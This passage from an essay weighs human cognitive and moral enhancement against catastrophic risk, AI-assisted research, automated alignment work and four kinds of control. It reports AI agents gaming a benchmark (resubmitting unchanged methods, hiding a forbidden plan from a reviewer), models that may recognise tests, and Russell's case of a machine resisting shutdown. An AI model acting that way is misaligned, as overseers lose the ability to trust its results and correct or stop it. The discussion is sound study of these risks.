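The premise that knowledge spreads the power to do harm may apply more strongly to AI. Someone who took a memory drug would still need years of study to become a competent chemist, whereas an AI assistant can give its user that knowledge immediately. This could also raise the average *p*, because people who now have dangerous skills mostly acquired them through long training, among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and they have careers to lose. Suppose that 10,000 such experts each have a yearly probability of one in ten million, which gives a total yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. If AI gives the same ability to 90,000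 untrained people, each with a probability of one in a million, the number of capable people increases tenfold and the risk rises almost ninetyfold, to 8.7 per cent.

However, unlike a drug, an AI system can decline a harmful request, and the company that runs it can keep records, report a user or withdraw the service. So the company's motives also matter, as does whatever the system itself pursues. These safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, which people can download, alter and run on their own machines.

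An AI system that explains a procedure also doesn't give its user the practical skill to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 laboratory novices to attempt a series of biological tasks with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) and five in the internet group (about 7 per cent) completed the core series. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though each difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

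The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI turned novices into experts, but its results are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. It is best read as evidence that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in the summer of 2025, which would have kept *N* well below the number of people with access to a chatbot.

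### A vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, describes a similar danger without assuming that anyone becomes more intelligent. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its ability to prevent crime and to govern itself globally. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of his paper, quotes his definition of devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

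One of his cases, "easy nukes", closely fits the formula. It is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the few people willing to use it make devastation extremely likely. With a million capable people and *p* at one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be over 99 per cent.

Persson and Savulescu want to reduce *p*. Bostrom thinks some fraction of people would choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating, and he looks to policing and global governance to stop them. His approach has the stronger case if *N* becomes very large. With 10 million capable people, a moral enhancement that cut the danger from each by nine tenths would still leave a yearly risk of 63 per cent. But policing that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would probably require watching nearly everyone, and the watchers might abuse that power. Bostrom discusses such drawbacks, and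 thinks the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

Nobody knows whether there is a possible technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it. More intelligence would bring forward both dangerous and protective inventions, and the order in which they arrive may matter more than the speed.

### The costs of waiting

If moral enhancement has to come first, people could wait a long time for it. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that finding a biological moral enhancement would take major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might speed up. Scientific progress increases the danger, but holding it back may prevent people from ever finding a moral enhancement.

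Whether a period of greater danger is worth accepting depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is now 0.1 per cent, and that cognitive enhancement would raise it to 1 per cent for 20 years, after which a moral enhancement would bring it down to 0.01 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe during those 20 years would be about 18 per cent. Staying at 0.1 per cent would become the more dangerous choice only after roughly 220 years. So Fenton's point can justify going faster, but only if the moral enhancement arrives, works well and soon reaches almost everyone. Her case is stronger if *N* will grow anyway, because slowing down would then prolong a danger that was already increasing.

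Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared it to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They assume people already live well, but the gain could be enormous for someone facing disease, disability or a failed harvest. She adds that failing to enhance people might itself be fatal, since better scientists and economists might be able to halt climate change in time.

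Harris also objects to delay, because people die every day from causes that faster research could have prevented. He thinks it reckless to hold back science for a moral enhancement that may never come. A catastrophe that meets Bostrom's threshold would kill at least 15 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, or 1.2 billion. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk therefore means an average of at least 1.2 million more deaths a year. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so curing it completely would outweigh an additional yearly risk of up to about 0.8 percentage points, if we count only deaths and the catastrophe is no worse than the threshold.

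On these assumptions, Harris is right if enhancement leaves a few thousand people able to cause a catastrophe, and wrong if it leaves a million able to and there are no good defences. His case is weaker if the catastrophe would be extinction, because that would kill over six times as many people and prevent all later generations from existing. His example of asteroids doesn't help him much, because on the usual estimates one a kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, a yearly risk some 500 times smaller than 0.1 per cent.

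Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to halt cognitive enhancement, which they agree may be needed to develop moral enhancement. "Why can't we have both?" they ask. Having both is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open what people should do if cognitive enhancement is ready first, as AI assistants already are. *The current debate* proposes combining cognitive and moral enhancement in a single treatment, so that *N* would grow only by adding people whose *p* had fallen. That would solve the timing problem, but nobody knows how to make the moral part of the treatment.

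### Accidents and those who refuse

Accidents contribute to *p* as well as malice. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its village idiots, and that one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If half the danger came from accidents, even perfect moral enhancement would only cut a yearly risk of 63 per cent to about 39 per cent. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient. Harris hopes that cognitive enhancement would make people less careless. It might, but if it made ten times as many people capable of causing an accident and halved the rate at which each of them did so, accidents would still become five times as common.

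Harris also objects that Persson and Savulescu's remedy must reach everybody, and even then would only reduce malice rather than eliminate it. This standard is too demanding, because halving everyone's *p* halves a small risk, which is worth doing even though some risk remains.

A bigger problem is that people who want to kill millions are unlikely to volunteer for a treatment that would stop them wanting to. If a perfect moral enhancement reached a random nine tenths of a million capable people, the yearly risk would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent. If instead the tenth who refused it accounted for nine tenths of the danger, the risk would fall only to 59 per cent. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, similarly objects that the whole programme needs people to make a good moral choice, yet assumes that their moral deficiencies prevent them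 from making such choices.

Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a way around both this problem and the delay. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive the more sophisticated cognitive enhancements, after psychological screening to exclude people who might want to cause mass destruction. Once the researchers had found a safe moral enhancement, anyone could have it, and those who took it could have the cognitive enhancements too. Moral enhancement would be voluntary, but ambitious people would have a reason to accept it.

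With 1,000 researchers and *p* at one in a million, the risk in the first stage would be 0.1 per cent a year, or 0.01 per cent if screening removed nine tenths of the danger. The main weakness is that the enhancement could leak. A 5 per cent chance of a leak that gave a million other people the ability to cause a catastrophe would add about 3 percentage points to the following year's risk, some 300 times the risk from the screened researchers. Gordon and Ragonese acknowledge that leaks could happen, but think the dangers people already face justify the risk. Their argument is convincing only if those dangers are about as large as the risk from a leak and the research has a good chance of succeeding.

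The first stage is already over for AI, because companies have sold capable assistants to the public for years. They could still reserve their most dangerous capabilities for screened users, which would keep *N* down. But the second stage needs a moral enhancement that nobody has, and a test that a determined liar couldn't pass.

### Whether cleverer people are better people

All these calculations treat *N* and *p* as independent. If becoming more intelligent also made people less willing to cause harm, cognitive enhancement would raise *N* but lower *p*. Harris expects something like this because he thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs that reasoning and education can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and the law with greatly reducing racism over the last hundred years.

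Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, go further and argue that neither cognitive nor moral enhancement can properly aim at its own goal without also aiming at the other's. A man who memorises sports statistics while his friendships fall apart knows a lot, but he isn't flourishing intellectually, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wicked person can't be wise, so cognitive enhancement in the full sense must aim at something moral. Moral enhancement must also aim at something cognitive, because compassion and gratitude are central to being good, and on a widely held view such emotions partly consist of judgements, for instance that someone has done you a favour.

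This shows that the best kind of cognitive enhancement would include a moral one, but not that actual products do. A system that answers questions about chemistry can make a poisoner more effective without making him wise, and calling this an incomplete enhancement would not protect his victims. Carter and Gordon's practical advice still holds despite this objection. They recommend dropping the two labels and asking what else each enhancement will do, including whether it will lead people to treat one another better and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. In the formula, that means estimating its effects on *N* and *p* together.

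Some historical evidence is encouraging. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* notes that average American IQ rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002, and that the number of international conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. But nuclear deterrence also spread in those years, among many other changes, and several very deadly wars have broken out since. Persson and Savulescu are also worried about exceptional people with exceptional weapons, and figures on average IQ and ordinary wars don't measure that risk.

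Persson and Savulescu give a better reason for doubt, which is that people often know what is right but fail to do it. Harris himself calls us "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. More knowledge doesn't help someone who already knows enough. Persson and Savulescu cite hormone treatment that lowers the sex drive of paedophiles, and say that no form of cognitive enhancement reduces the risk to children as effectively.

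Their own remedy has made little progress, however. Researchers have studied drugs such as oxytocin, which seems to increase trust, and propranolol, which may weaken some racial biases. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu conceded that finding and applying suitable techniques would take time, "quite possibly too much time". Harris doubts that any drug could remove only the bad emotions. He thinks a person who felt no strong aversion towards someone who had tortured a relative would be missing part of a moral life. He also values the freedom to do wrong, which Milton called being "free to fall", because he sees no virtue in doing what you can't avoid. Persson and Savulescu answer that a treated person would act well for the same reasons as people who are already good, and nobody thinks those people are unfree.

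### AI moral advisers

AI might offer another route to moral enhancement, through advice that people can ignore and without altering their brains. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed a system that would learn its user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fitted those principles. Gordon and Ragonese mention a Socratic adviser, which asks questions instead of giving verdicts, as something their enhanced researchers could study.

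An adviser that makes recommendations could prevent many ordinary failures. Somebody who wants to give money where it will save the most lives may not have time to compare charities, and a hospital committee may overlook a group of patients. But the adviser starts from the user's own principles, so it would help a fanatic follow his more consistently. The designers could rule out some principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu allow, but then the fanatic would not use it. A Socratic adviser has a somewhat better chance of changing his mind, because it might expose a false belief behind his hatred, but he would still have to be willing to talk to it honestly.

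Neither kind of adviser seems likely to reduce *p* much among the people who matter most to the calculation. Advice improves judgement more directly than it improves motivation, and Persson and Savulescu's complaint was that judgement isn't enough. Advisers may do more to prevent accidents, by prompting a careful but hurried scientist to think about who could be harmed if an experiment went wrong.

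The main objection, close to the one that Erler and Müller made, is that people who rely on a moral adviser will become worse at judging for themselves. Carter and Gordon give the example of Matilda, who asks a newspaper columnist how to live, receives a long list of good advice and follows all of it without wondering why any of it is true. If the list doesn't cover her situation, or if an item on it is wrong, she has no understanding to fall back on.

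The experiments on learning support this worry somewhat, but they mostly tested mathematics and code. Moral judgement may not fade in the same way, because people practise it constantly with their families and colleagues. To test this, a trial of moral advisers would have to take the adviser away, give its former users unfamiliar dilemmas and examine their reasons as well as their answers.

A Socratic adviser avoids the most obvious form of dependence, but it still chooses which questions to ask. If it always asks about consequences and never about promises, its users may come to neglect promises while believing they worked everything out for themselves. This would hardly matter with one user, but with a hundred million, a large part of humanity would have the same blind spot, and fewer people would think differently enough to notice it.

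## Whether augmented people would handle the risks of AI better

Even without malicious people, an AI system could cause a catastrophe if it pursued goals that nobody wanted and people couldn't stop it. More capable people might be better at preventing this, but they would also be better at building such a system, so it would probably arrive sooner.

Bostrom weighs these two effects in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He expects any gain in human intellectual ability to speed up most technology, including machine intelligence and "progress on the control problem", the problem of keeping a superintelligence from acting against its makers' intentions. If everything sped up by the same amount, only the dates would change. Augmentation therefore makes people safer only if it speeds up some things more than others.

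Bostrom thinks augmented people may handle the risks of AI better, because the control problem depends unusually heavily on foresight. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when a bridge collapses and the next one is built stronger. But the first failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again, so its makers would have to find the flaws in advance by thinking. AI development can also advance through trial and error and through faster computers, which Bostrom says reduce the skill needed to build AI. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety work more than it helps AI development.

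An earlier superintelligence could also end some dangers sooner. People risk asteroids and natural pandemics for as long as they remain exposed to them, and a well-made superintelligence could remove most dangers of this kind. Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could protect people from nanotechnology, which couldn't protect them from superintelligence. But the danger of creating a superintelligence comes from the transition itself, and hurrying doesn't reduce it. If other dangers carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, getting past them ten years sooner would avoid a risk of about 1 percentage point. If the hurry raised the risk of the transition from 10 to 12 per cent, people would be worse off.

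### Rate and time

A small model shows what the balance depends on. The amount of safety work that people complete before a dangerous system arrives is the yearly rate of work multiplied by the number of years left:

total safety work = rate × time.

If augmentation multiplies the rate of safety work by *s* and the rate of AI progress by *c*, the time left is divided by *c*, so the total amount of safety work is multiplied by *s*/*c*. The table starts from two invented figures, 100 units of safety work a year and 20 years left.

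| Case | Safety work a year | Years left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Safety work and AI progress both double | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Safety work triples, AI progress doubles | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Safety work doubles, AI progress triples | 200 | 6.7 | 1,333 |
| No augmentation, AI progress halves | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |

If safety work and AI development both double in speed, no more safety work gets done before AI reaches a given level. The bottleneck formula can be used to estimate which would speed up more. Suppose people think twice as fast, and thinking makes up 90 per cent of safety work but only half of AI development, where the rest is waiting for chips and training runs. Safety work then speeds up 1.82 times and AI development 1.33 times, so the total safety work done by that point rises by about 36 per cent. If the shares are swapped, it falls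 by about 27 per cent. Bostrom's argument from foresight amounts to a claim that the first pair of shares is closer to the truth.

Having less time left hurts any process that takes a fixed number of years, even when the total amount of work done stays the same. If governments need 12 years to negotiate and ratify a treaty on AI, they have time for it when 20 years are left but not when 10 are. The same is true of a court case, or of a new inspectorate that needs staff with long experience. Augmentation might shorten the drafting, but elections would still come every few years.

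The model treats the rate of safety work as steady, which is doubtful. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a map of the book's arguments, Gregor Betz reports that Bostrom considers the possibility that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. Starting that effort early would then give people more time to prepare, because the builders would begin with weaker technology and take longer. If most safety work comes in the last few years, losing some of the earlier years matters less than the model suggests.

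The model also assumes that two researchers do twice as much as one. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that this is less true of safety than of AI development. ("FAI" means friendly AI, a system whose goals are good for people.) He thought safety work depended more on mathematics and insight, with each step building on the last, whereas developers could assemble a dangerous AI from many separately made pieces. Economic growth would therefore help the developers more. He wished the deadline were 2055 instead of 2035.

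Suppose safety requires ten discoveries in sequence, each taking two years. Hiring twice as many people doesn't shorten those 20 years by much. If growth doubles the pace of AI by adding people, the dangerous system arrives after 10 years instead of 20, with only about five discoveries made. But if augmentation doubles the speed at which everybody thinks, all ten are ready after 10 years. On Yudkowsky's premise, then, making people think faster is less dangerous than making the economy bigger.

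Others disputed the premise. One reader replied that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential. Another thought extra money would help safety more than chip-making, because investors had already put so much into chips. Katja Grace argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should make work in a given field less parallel, which would help projects that are hard to divide. According to a reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also seems to doubt that safety research is harder to divide than AI research. Nobody in these exchanges had measurements, so the value of *s*/*c* remained a matter of judgement.

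### Choosing what to speed up

People can also try to change *s*/*c* deliberately. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, especially those that affect existential risk. In the model, this means raising *s* without raising *c*, or reducing *c*. A new method for detecting deception in AI systems would count as protective if it did little to make them more powerful.

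In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) found the principle "hard to disagree with" but complained that Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. For instance, Bostrom examined research on copying human brains into computers but reached no strong conclusion about whether people should promote it.

Cognitive enhancement is just as hard to classify. Betz maps an argument on each side, both based on the principle. One is that enhancement is dangerous because it is one path to superintelligence. The other is that it is protective because it prepares people to tackle the control problem. Applying the principle requires estimating which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between kinds of augmentation. A drug that helps everyone concentrate would help AI developers as much as safety researchers. If far more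 people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, most of the extra work would go into making it powerful, even if *s* and *c* were equal. A tool that only helps inspectors find flaws would be a better choice.

### AI tools for human judgement

Some researchers want to apply the principle to AI itself, by speeding up the development of the kinds of AI that improve human judgement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought give grounds for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that some decisions will come too early to leave to a future superintelligence, so people will have to make them with whatever judgement they have at the time. They therefore reject the view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose all power, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems.

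Forethought has proposed speeding up the development of AI tools that help people foresee dangers and cooperate against them. The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator connected with the Future of Life Institute, supports similar work under the name "AI for human reasoning". The proposed tools fall roughly into four kinds.

A forecasting tool might estimate the chance that the next generation of AI models will be able to break into a power grid. An argument checker might examine a company's claim that its model is safe because it passed 500 tests, and point out that the model may have recognised them as tests. A negotiation tool could help two governments that would each slow AI development if the other did, but don't want to reveal their terms first. If both trusted the tool, they could give it their limits in confidence and learn only whether an agreement was possible. An oversight tool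 could read millions of records of AI agents' actions and pass the most suspicious few hundred to a person.

These tools would mostly raise *s*, and a negotiation tool might also shorten some of the work that depends on calendar time. They count as augmentation because they would leave the decisions with people. But people would need a way to know when to trust them. If a forecasting tool gives each of 100 events a 20 per cent chance and about 20 happen, its users have a reason to rely on it for similar events. It would have no such record for the first superintelligence. Users who know less than the tool may also be bad at judging when to overrule it, like the people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help.

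A forecasting tool can also raise *c*. A program that predicts which experiments will succeed would save as much time for a company trying to build a more powerful model as for a safety researcher. Argument checking and oversight seem less likely to help both sides equally, although a company might deploy its agents more widely once it could supervise them well. That may be safe if the supervision works, but the added risk would offset some of the gain in safety.

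### Automated alignment research

The most direct way for AI to raise *s* is to do safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten faults that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of retraining a small language model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. The agents could read one another's findings, but they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A method failed if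 it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents tried to raise a score based on how far they had closed the gap between the original model's results and perfect ones. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 50 per cent of one gap and 8 per cent of the other would score √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20 per cent. Closing all of one gap and none of the other would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

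Scores rose for all ten faults. The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually reduced the fault in longer conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

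The contest favoured the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from their failures. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and selecting the best favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

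The agents replace researchers in devising and testing methods, but they augment researchers in the larger task of making a model safe, because people still decide which faults matter and how to measure them. The human share may already be shrinking, though. In another experiment, 30 groups of agents started from a researcher's idea and 30 chose their own direction, and both sets did about equally well.

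Even so, the agents still depended on human research. They all began by surveying the published literature, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy built on a remedy that human researchers had published. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Preventing the agents from reading one another's results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, as the collective-brain view would predict, though each of these figures comes from a single run. The experiment shows that researchers may not need to direct the agents on problems like these, but it doesn't show that the agents could do without a field of human researchers to learn from.

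The agents also needed watching, as a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

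They also tested whether a weaker model could improve the alignment of a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies may want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data, only about 2,400 examples, for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the test couldn't reveal faults outside the ten. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme, and the company has an interest in the conclusion that its models can do this work.

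This is reasonable evidence that AI can raise *s* for faults that people know how to measure. We can infer little from it about *s*/*c*, because the same agents could search for ways to make models more powerful, and there are plenty of benchmarks for that too. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability. The most serious faults may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each experiment would take much longer, whereas feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Bostrom expected the opposite, that safety would gain more because it depends on insight. But people would still have to check a machine's insights, and that may be the slowest step.

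### Augmenting people first

Yudkowsky rejects the plan of letting AI do safety research, and would rather halt advanced AI and make people more intelligent by biological means. Earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, he doubted that biological enhancement could arrive before AI. He compared enhancing humans to turning a living bird into a jumbo jet in small steps, without killing the bird. He thought it would be easier to build the jet first and have it upgrade the bird.

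Yudkowsky once seemed to hope that he could solve the safety problem himself. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Ben Goertzel (2015) recalls that Yudkowsky's institute once gave the impression that he might announce a solution "any day now", and that Yudkowsky later became more impressed by how hard the problem was and how easily people fool themselves. If AI is easier to build than better brains and nobody can make AI safe in time, enhancement can come first only if people stop building AI.

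Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took that position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, they say that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and those who believe they have a solution are unlikely to be right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing that they had learned to make gold. An alchemist's mistake harmed few people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake about superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares also argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that there will be no second try.

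Yudkowsky and Soares object to automated research because they think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous. They also argue that people have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check that its proposals are safe. Chen and colleagues' agents did not face this difficulty, because they could use benchmarks to check whether each method had worked. Their success is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but it counts against any broader claim that AI can't help with alignment at all.

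Enhanced people, by contrast, would come "pre-aligned", because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations, and would expect an idea to work only when it actually would. They believe alignment calls for the sort of thinking that led Einstein to general relativity from a few clues, long before satellites confirmed that clocks in orbit run at a different rate. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the site, adds that more intelligent people might write better treaties, and that if they sped up science there would be less reason to hurry towards AI.

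Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first. They say enhancement can't "run alongside AI development" because even enhanced researchers would need many years or decades and would lose a race. In the model's terms, they want to bring *c* close to zero before raising *s*.

Biological enhancement is slow. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace's notes on Bostrom's book, reports his view that better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns, and that genetic enhancement may become easier as methods improve but must wait for children to grow up. If it takes 10 years to develop a safe method of choosing or editing embryos, 25 for the children to become researchers, and 20 for them to solve the problem, the halt would have to last 55 years. Changing the brains of living adults would save most of the 25 years, but the methods listed on the book's website, which include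 editing genes in the adult brain and connecting it to a computer, are still speculative.

The size of the gain that supporters want makes this harder. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the average. He estimates that about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so probably nobody alive does. About one in a billion would reach six standard deviations, which is roughly eight people alive today. These figures assume that ability follows a bell curve far beyond what tests can measure. Nobody knows whether such people would have the self-knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, and both writers acknowledge that plenty of brilliant scientists have clung to wrong theories.

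Yudkowsky and Soares say it is still "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. They say only that it deserves much more investment, and they want people to explore other approaches too. They accept that enhanced people might seize power, but think this risk is manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly and they work within a well-designed institution. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* is less confident, because people with far greater abilities would still be tribal and biased. The commenter would prefer to align AI first and then use it to enhance people faster and more safely, much like Yudkowsky's old image of the jet upgrading the bird.

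Goertzel objects to the premise behind the halt. He says Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments show that a catastrophe is possible, but that both men often write as if they had shown it to be likely. Waiting 55 years would mean a great many deaths that AI-assisted medicine might have prevented, which is much easier to justify if going ahead would probably cause extinction than if the danger is small.

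A long halt would also help researchers who had no enhancement. In the model, 55 extra years at 100 units a year would add 5,500 units of safety work to the original 2,000. If safety work adds up like this, most of the benefit would come from the halt rather than from enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that safety work does add up this way. They think ordinary researchers, like alchemists, could fill the 55 years with proposals without recognising which, if any, was right.

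## Control as a condition of benefit

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think nobody could control a superintelligence built today. Step 4 of Tegmark's argument assumes that people will succeed in controlling superintelligence. In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors raised the questions of who controls AI and whether anyone can. The second question is more basic, because who controls AI matters only if someone can control it.

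### Beneficial or controlled

Tegmark's best-known wording of the condition, "as long as we manage to keep the technology beneficial", is close to circular and leaves both questions unanswered. No disaster could disprove a claim with this condition, because in a disaster the technology would not have stayed beneficial.

He has also made the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. MIT News quotes him telling the Guardian that the optimistic scenario is to develop superintelligence "in a way that allows us to control it and benefit from it". Here control and benefit are separate, so people might be unable to control AI, or might benefit from it without controlling it.

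The claim that control brings benefits easily becomes circular, because control can be defined as producing good outcomes. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related ideas, and one of them is "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it".

Yampolskiy argues that people will never fully control advanced AI. He accepts that they can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, because they can check all of its code. But he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and says that partial safety does not exist when humanity's survival is at stake. He points out that nobody has proved that the problem can be solved.

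That is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a guarantee, but a weaker reason to give up. No aircraft or power station is completely safe either, and a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be far better than a 20 per cent risk. Step 4 requires enough control to make a good outcome likely, but not perfect control.

### Four kinds of control

"Control" can mean at least four things: the system does what its user intends; people can correct or stop it; society can still replace it or go back to living without it; and users keep command of their own judgement, so they can tell when to accept its output. Any one of these can hold while the other three fail.

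Suppose a defence minister orders a system that will answer any missile attack, and it does exactly what he intended. The Future of Life Institute warns that designers would make autonomous weapons extremely difficult to turn off, so that an enemy couldn't disable them. The minister's own generals can't turn this one off either. Neighbouring countries have built the same thing, so none of them dares to give it up. The minister's only information about the border comes from the system, and he stopped questioning it years ago.

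An engineer at a national electricity grid is in the opposite position. She can instantly halt the program that runs the grid whenever she likes, but it keeps cutting off villages she told it to spare. The country has closed its old control rooms and lost the people who worked in them, so it can manage without the program for an hour but not for a week. She has also forgotten how a grid should behave, so she rarely knows when to stop the program.

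A city that licenses fifty driverless taxis for a year can still change course by letting the licence lapse and putting on more buses. It can do this even if the taxis take people to the wrong addresses, have no button to stop them on the way, and carry passengers who have stopped noticing where they are going.

Finally, imagine a doctor in a health service that leaves prescribing to an AI system. She examines every patient before she looks at its advice, and her judgement is still good enough to see when it is wrong. But her judgement makes no difference to what is prescribed, because the system does not follow her instructions, nobody at her hospital can switch it off, and the health service has no other way of issuing medicines.

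Definitions of alignment usually cover only the first kind of control. Yampolskiy quotes one under which an AI is aligned with a person over a set of choices if, whenever the person considers one choice at least as good as another, the AI does too. The missile system could meet this definition. So could a system that was indifferent between all the choices, since it would rank each as at least as good as any other. Companies that advertise an AI as under its user's control usually mean the first kind too, but the 2014 question of whether anyone could control AI at all was mainly about the second and third.

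### Why a capable system might resist correction

Stuart Russell made the best-known case for the second kind of control in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says that engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and build it to achieve it as well as it can. But people are bad at stating everything they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. If a weak machine has the wrong objective, its owner notices, switches it off and tries again. A capable machine might stop its owner from switching it off. Even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

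The Future of Life Institute gives a larger example, in which people ask a superintelligence to carry out an ambitious geoengineering project. The system damages the ecosystem as a side effect and treats people's attempts to stop it as a threat to the project.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would aim to satisfy human preferences but would have to learn them from how people behave. In his example, a robot called Robbie is about to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she will like the hotel, so it assumes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

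If Robbie books immediately, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. But it can also tell Harriet the plan and let her switch it off if she objects. There is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the hotel and stops the booking, which is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she likes it, and in that case it is worth +30 on average. Waiting for her is therefore worth

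0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Robbie does better by leaving the switch alone, because Harriet knows something that it doesn't. This holds for other ranges too. If *U* is the unknown value of the plan, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), since Harriet blocks the plan whenever *U* is negative. That average is never lower than the value of going ahead or of switching off, and it is higher than both whenever the plan might be either good or bad.

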